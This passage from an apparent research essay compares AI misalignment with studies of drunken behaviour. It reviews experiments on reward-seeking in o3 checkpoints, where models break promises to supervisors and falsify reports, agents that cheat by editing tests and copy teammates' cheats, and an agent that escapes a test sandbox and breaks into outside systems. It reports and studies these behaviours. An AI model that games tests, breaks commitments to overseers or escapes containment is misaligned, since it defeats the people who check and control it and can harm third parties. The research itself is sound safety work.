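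### Damage as well as a change of character

Some evidence also supports the impairment account. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training damages a model's ability to play characters at all. They had models answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different people, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of its answers before extra training, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Each character also answered repeated questions less consistently.

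The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so the inconsistency isn't a general loss of ability. But much of it also appeared after training on secure code, which suggests that extra training of any kind causes some of it. The characters' average answers also moved further apart, which is unexpected if the characters are collapsing, although more extreme answers alone could widen the gaps.

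In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models either on answers in the voice of an evil character or on wrong advice. The evil character's answers made the models malicious but barely changed their exam scores, while the wrong advice lowered the scores and produced hardly any malice. Impairment therefore can't be the main reason those models turned malicious. But both studies changed the models' weights, so neither shows whether a jailbreak disrupts a model in the same way.

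### What steering cannot settle

Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but the model may normally produce that behaviour in some other way. Similarly, a doctor can make a patient's leg kick by tapping the knee, although people usually kick voluntarily rather than by reflex.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a related point with some algebra. For small changes, the effect of steering on the output is approximately Jv, where J is a table of how strongly each activation affects each possible next word. If some other direction w has no effect on the output, so that Jw = 0, then

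$$J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv$$

and steering with v + w works exactly as well as steering with v. Many different directions can therefore pass the same test, and passing it doesn't show which one the model uses. In one case, two directions for positive sentiment that pointed in largely opposite ways had similar effects. This doesn't make steering worthless, because the random features that Vetter and colleagues tried hardly ever produced misalignment. It does mean that "the evil direction" is a more definite name than the evidence supports.

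Steering a model along a direction can also change how it talks without much changing what it does. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of trust and cooperation, steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis and many persona directions. This changed the amount of money the model sent by at most 42 cents.

These methods also cannot show that a model has no drives except those of its characters. Wang and colleagues started from misbehaviour they already knew about and used 44 short questions to search for its cause. A motive that appears only during long tasks, or only when the model has something to gain, could easily have been missing from the answers.

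## Evidence for motives that no script supplied

A model could also pick up a motive from reinforcement learning, without having read about it. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it does whatever it expects its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) to reward, even when its developers intended something else. "Motive" here means only that the model behaves differently when its information about rewards changes, and doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

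Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that learned to spin a boat in circles for points. The program was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that avoids cheating only because a grader might catch it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as the designers wanted.

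### Teaching a model what its grader wants

That last case shows why reward-seeking is hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies then write in the style they were taught the grader prefers, the grader's preferences influence the model more than users' preferences do.

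The documents described what the grader rewarded, but never showed an AI acting on it. If they had, the model could have imitated that AI, as the models in Tice and colleagues' experiment may have done. The conflict between two authorities was also necessary. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

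Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This trend was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. When the documents set two of the grader's opponents against each other, the results changed comparatively little between checkpoints, so the later checkpoints had not just become better at absorbing documents.

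They also tried a conflict with more at stake. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and the leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, it was the reverse. Each model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its task. These are the percentages of attempts in which it broke the promise:

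| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

For the coding tests, Højmark and colleagues measured such gaps in log-odds, because a percentage that is already near 0 or 100 has little room to move. The same measure gives these gaps for the promises:

$$\text{Late} = \ln\frac{0.87}{0.13} - \ln\frac{0.09}{0.91} \approx 4.2$$

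$$\text{Early} = \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} - \ln\frac{0.24}{0.76} \approx 0.7$$

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and by about 2 in the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 87 percent does not mean that learning the grader rewarded finishing made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. Both results are what one would expect from a model that already assumed graders care about finished tasks.

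The checkpoints all came from the same training run, so they shared the same pretraining. A script account that relies only on pretraining text about AI therefore doesn't explain why the late checkpoint followed the grader so much more closely. Reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation. It also gives the disinhibition account a motive it had lacked, one that comes from rewards and that safety training might later suppress. But the experiment involved no jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that a jailbreak would release this motive.

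Another check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests instead of solving the problem. On one feature of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the ordinary version.

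The evidence from o3 still comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji describes trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and finding no effect. That was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked. They had needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results. The null result is therefore hard to interpret, but the need for so much adjustment is also a reason for someone else to repeat the positive result.

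### How a defender of the script account could answer

The best reply is that reinforcement learning selects a role. Under the persona selection model, each rewarded answer is evidence about the Assistant's character. People have written a great deal about pupils who learn only what will be on the exam and employees who care only about their bonus. If thousands of rewarded answers look like the work of such a person, the AI may come to play one. Later checkpoints had the same characters available as earlier ones but had been trained on more evidence for this one.

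Facts about a character can change how a model plays it. Marks and colleagues report that Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of it doing so. Højmark's documents could have worked the same way, by filling in details of the Assistant's situation.

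The statements about Pangolin, however, described its behaviour, whereas Højmark's documents described only what earned a high score. To get from "the grader likes single quotes" to using single quotes, the character has to care about the grader. The late checkpoint took that step much more often than the early one, so even if this reply is right, reinforcement learning is responsible for how strongly the model follows the grader.

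Inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for behaviour they would normally discourage, could help to decide between the two explanations. If developers ask for the highest score by any means, a model that gets it is not showing greed, just as a model that writes insecure code on request is not showing malice. The role explanation therefore predicts less reward-seeking afterwards, while the wording of the request should have less effect on a habit built directly by rewards. Højmark and colleagues report that such prompts can partly reduce the misalignment that follows from reward hacking, but can still have undesirable effects in new situations. This gives the defender some support, though it concerns a related problem.

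### Why reward-seeking can spread

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Because most arguments on the subject have been qualitative, they propose a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure the pressures responsible.

The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, shows how selection can spread a trait that nobody chose. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. In its simplest form, it is

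$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here z is how strongly an output shows the trait, w is how much training favours that output, and a bar means an average. If outputs with the trait tend to score higher, the covariance is positive and the trait becomes more common, even if the grader does not assess the trait itself.

Suppose that 10 percent of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. These answers score 0.8 on average, and the rest score 0.6. Each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores. The covariance between reasoning about the grader and score is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.018, and the average score is 0.62. The share of answers that involve this reasoning therefore rises by about 3 percentage points in the first round. After ten rounds, it would be about 66 percent.

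If no answer shows the trait to begin with, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread. The script account therefore remains important, because it can help explain where the first few answers that mention a grader come from. Human writing about exams and incentives is a likely source. Reinforcement learning could then turn an occasional line from that writing into the model's usual way of working.

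*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare reward-seeking with habits that score well without any thought of reward. More varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win. This makes sense because a trick for one kind of puzzle is useless on the next, while working out what the grader wants can help with both. With enough variety, reward-seeking can take over in the model even when it starts out very rare. A toy model can't establish whether real training is varied enough for this to happen.

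### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Models also respond to what other models do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong and would fail any correct solution. Vaid told them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated anyway. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

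This resembles drinkers who behave differently from one bar to the next. The model's weights stayed the same, and only its team changed. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the team's record showed the approach was acceptable. Approval had an effect even when there was no cheat to copy. When lone agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence.

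Rejecting a cheat did surprisingly little to stop it from spreading, which suggests that agents were not only following what the group approved of. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. In another, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that the teammate responsible had been penalised. Most agents who read this still copied the cheat, though the rate fell from 96 to 68 percent.

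One explanation is that reinforcement learning had given the agents a strong tendency to get tests to pass, and they learned how from the cheat. The penalty is some evidence against this, at least if the tendency is reward-seeking, because a model that seeks reward should avoid what gets punished. The agents may simply have copied the only working code they could see. But when Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat with no name attached, only 12 of 60 cheated, so having a method wasn't enough for most of them.

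The results therefore favour a mixture of permission and method over either alone. They do not show that the agents had a lasting motive to cheat. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 percent, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record was empty). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39 percent compared with 32 percent). Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which suggests that training can largely prevent the copying.

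### A four-group experiment for models

Researchers could adapt the balanced placebo design to test whether a model misbehaves because of its training or because of what it believes about its training. For example, they could take a model and a copy that they had trained further until it stopped refusing requests. They would tell half the instances of each that their safety training had been removed, and the other half that it was intact.

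Complying with harmful requests would be a poor measure, because the alteration changes that directly. The researchers should instead count misconduct that nobody asked for, such as threatening the user or sabotaging a task. The accounts predict the following:

| Group | Disinhibition | Script | Impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told altered, altered (alcohol group) | Misbehaves | Misbehaves | Makes more errors, some of them harmful |
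| Told altered, intact (placebo group) | Behaves as usual | Misbehaves | Behaves as usual |
| Told intact, altered (antiplacebo group) | Misbehaves | Behaves as usual | Makes the same errors as the alcohol group |
| Told intact, intact (control group) | Behaves as usual | Behaves as usual | Behaves as usual |

The script account predicts misconduct in the placebo group only if the model has learned that AI systems without safety training misbehave. Researchers could ask the model beforehand how such systems behave, so that nobody can choose the script after seeing the results.

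Reward-seeking would make the table harder to interpret. A model told that its safety training is gone may also infer that nobody is grading it for safety any more. A reward-seeking model might then misbehave in the placebo group, and the result would look like support for the script account. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell some instances that their safety training was gone but that a grader would still penalise harm.

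A message about missing safety training could also hint at what the user wants. Højmark's approach of teaching beliefs through documents would reduce this problem, as long as the documents didn't describe how such a model behaves. Another group of models that believed researchers had altered something harmless, such as their knowledge of chess, would also help. The people who expected marijuana served much the same purpose in Alioto's experiment.

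Disguise would be a problem here too, since drinkers often suspect a trick and models can suspect a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. The antiplacebo group would be especially hard to deceive for long. Once an altered model has answered a request that it would normally refuse, that answer makes the claim that its training is intact less believable, so the first answer would be the cleanest evidence.

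Højmark's experiment on promises is a close relative of this design, because it crossed the amount of reinforcement learning with a belief about the grader. The arithmetic used for Marlatt's taste test gives these average effects, in percentage points:

$$\text{Belief} = \frac{87 + 40}{2} - \frac{9 + 24}{2} = 47$$

$$\text{Training} = \frac{87 + 9}{2} - \frac{40 + 24}{2} = 16$$

The main result is the interaction between the belief and the amount of reinforcement learning, which the averages don't show. The belief made a difference of 78 points after a lot of reinforcement learning and 16 points after less. Bushman and Cooper suspected that drunken aggression needs both the drug and the belief, and the corresponding pattern is much clearer here than it ever was in drinkers. But the experiment can't fill in the table above, because these checkpoints had no safety training to alter and were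 told about their grader rather than about themselves. Wang and colleagues' version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse comes closer to one row, the antiplacebo group, and it did not misbehave generally before it was trained on bad advice.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Researchers can give people alcohol without their knowing it, but they can't give a model a jailbreak without its message, because a jailbreak is only text. Altering a model's weights or steering it comes closer to giving someone a disguised drink, because neither adds words to the conversation. But there is no reason to expect the same alteration to affect two models alike, whereas drinkers everywhere consume the same molecule.

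Drunkenness as an excuse is also hard to apply to a model. A man on Truk benefits from being thought drunk because his neighbours will remember the fight and judge him less harshly. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no lasting reputation to protect. The accepted label in Vaid's experiments gave permission in advance, but drunkenness also excuses the drinker afterwards.

Knowing that a drinker or an AI model is "only playing a role" shouldn't reassure anyone, because both can still do harm. The young men on Truk hurt one another after a single drink, and an agent with access to a computer can do damage whatever its motive. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI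 had relaxed some of the usual restrictions to measure what its models could do. The break-in was real whether the agent was playing a hacker or pursuing a high score.

The distinction between a script and a disposition may be less clear for models, since all their tendencies come from training. A model could first learn a way of thinking as a script from human writing, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen it until the model uses it on most tasks, at which point it would work like a drive.

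Researchers could still test how far the two have merged by telling Højmark's late checkpoint to play different characters, including some with no interest in exams or bonuses, and checking whether the grader's preferences still governed its code. If they did for every character, the role explanation would be hard to defend. If changing the character made the model ignore the grader, reward-seeking would look much more like a part it had learned to play.
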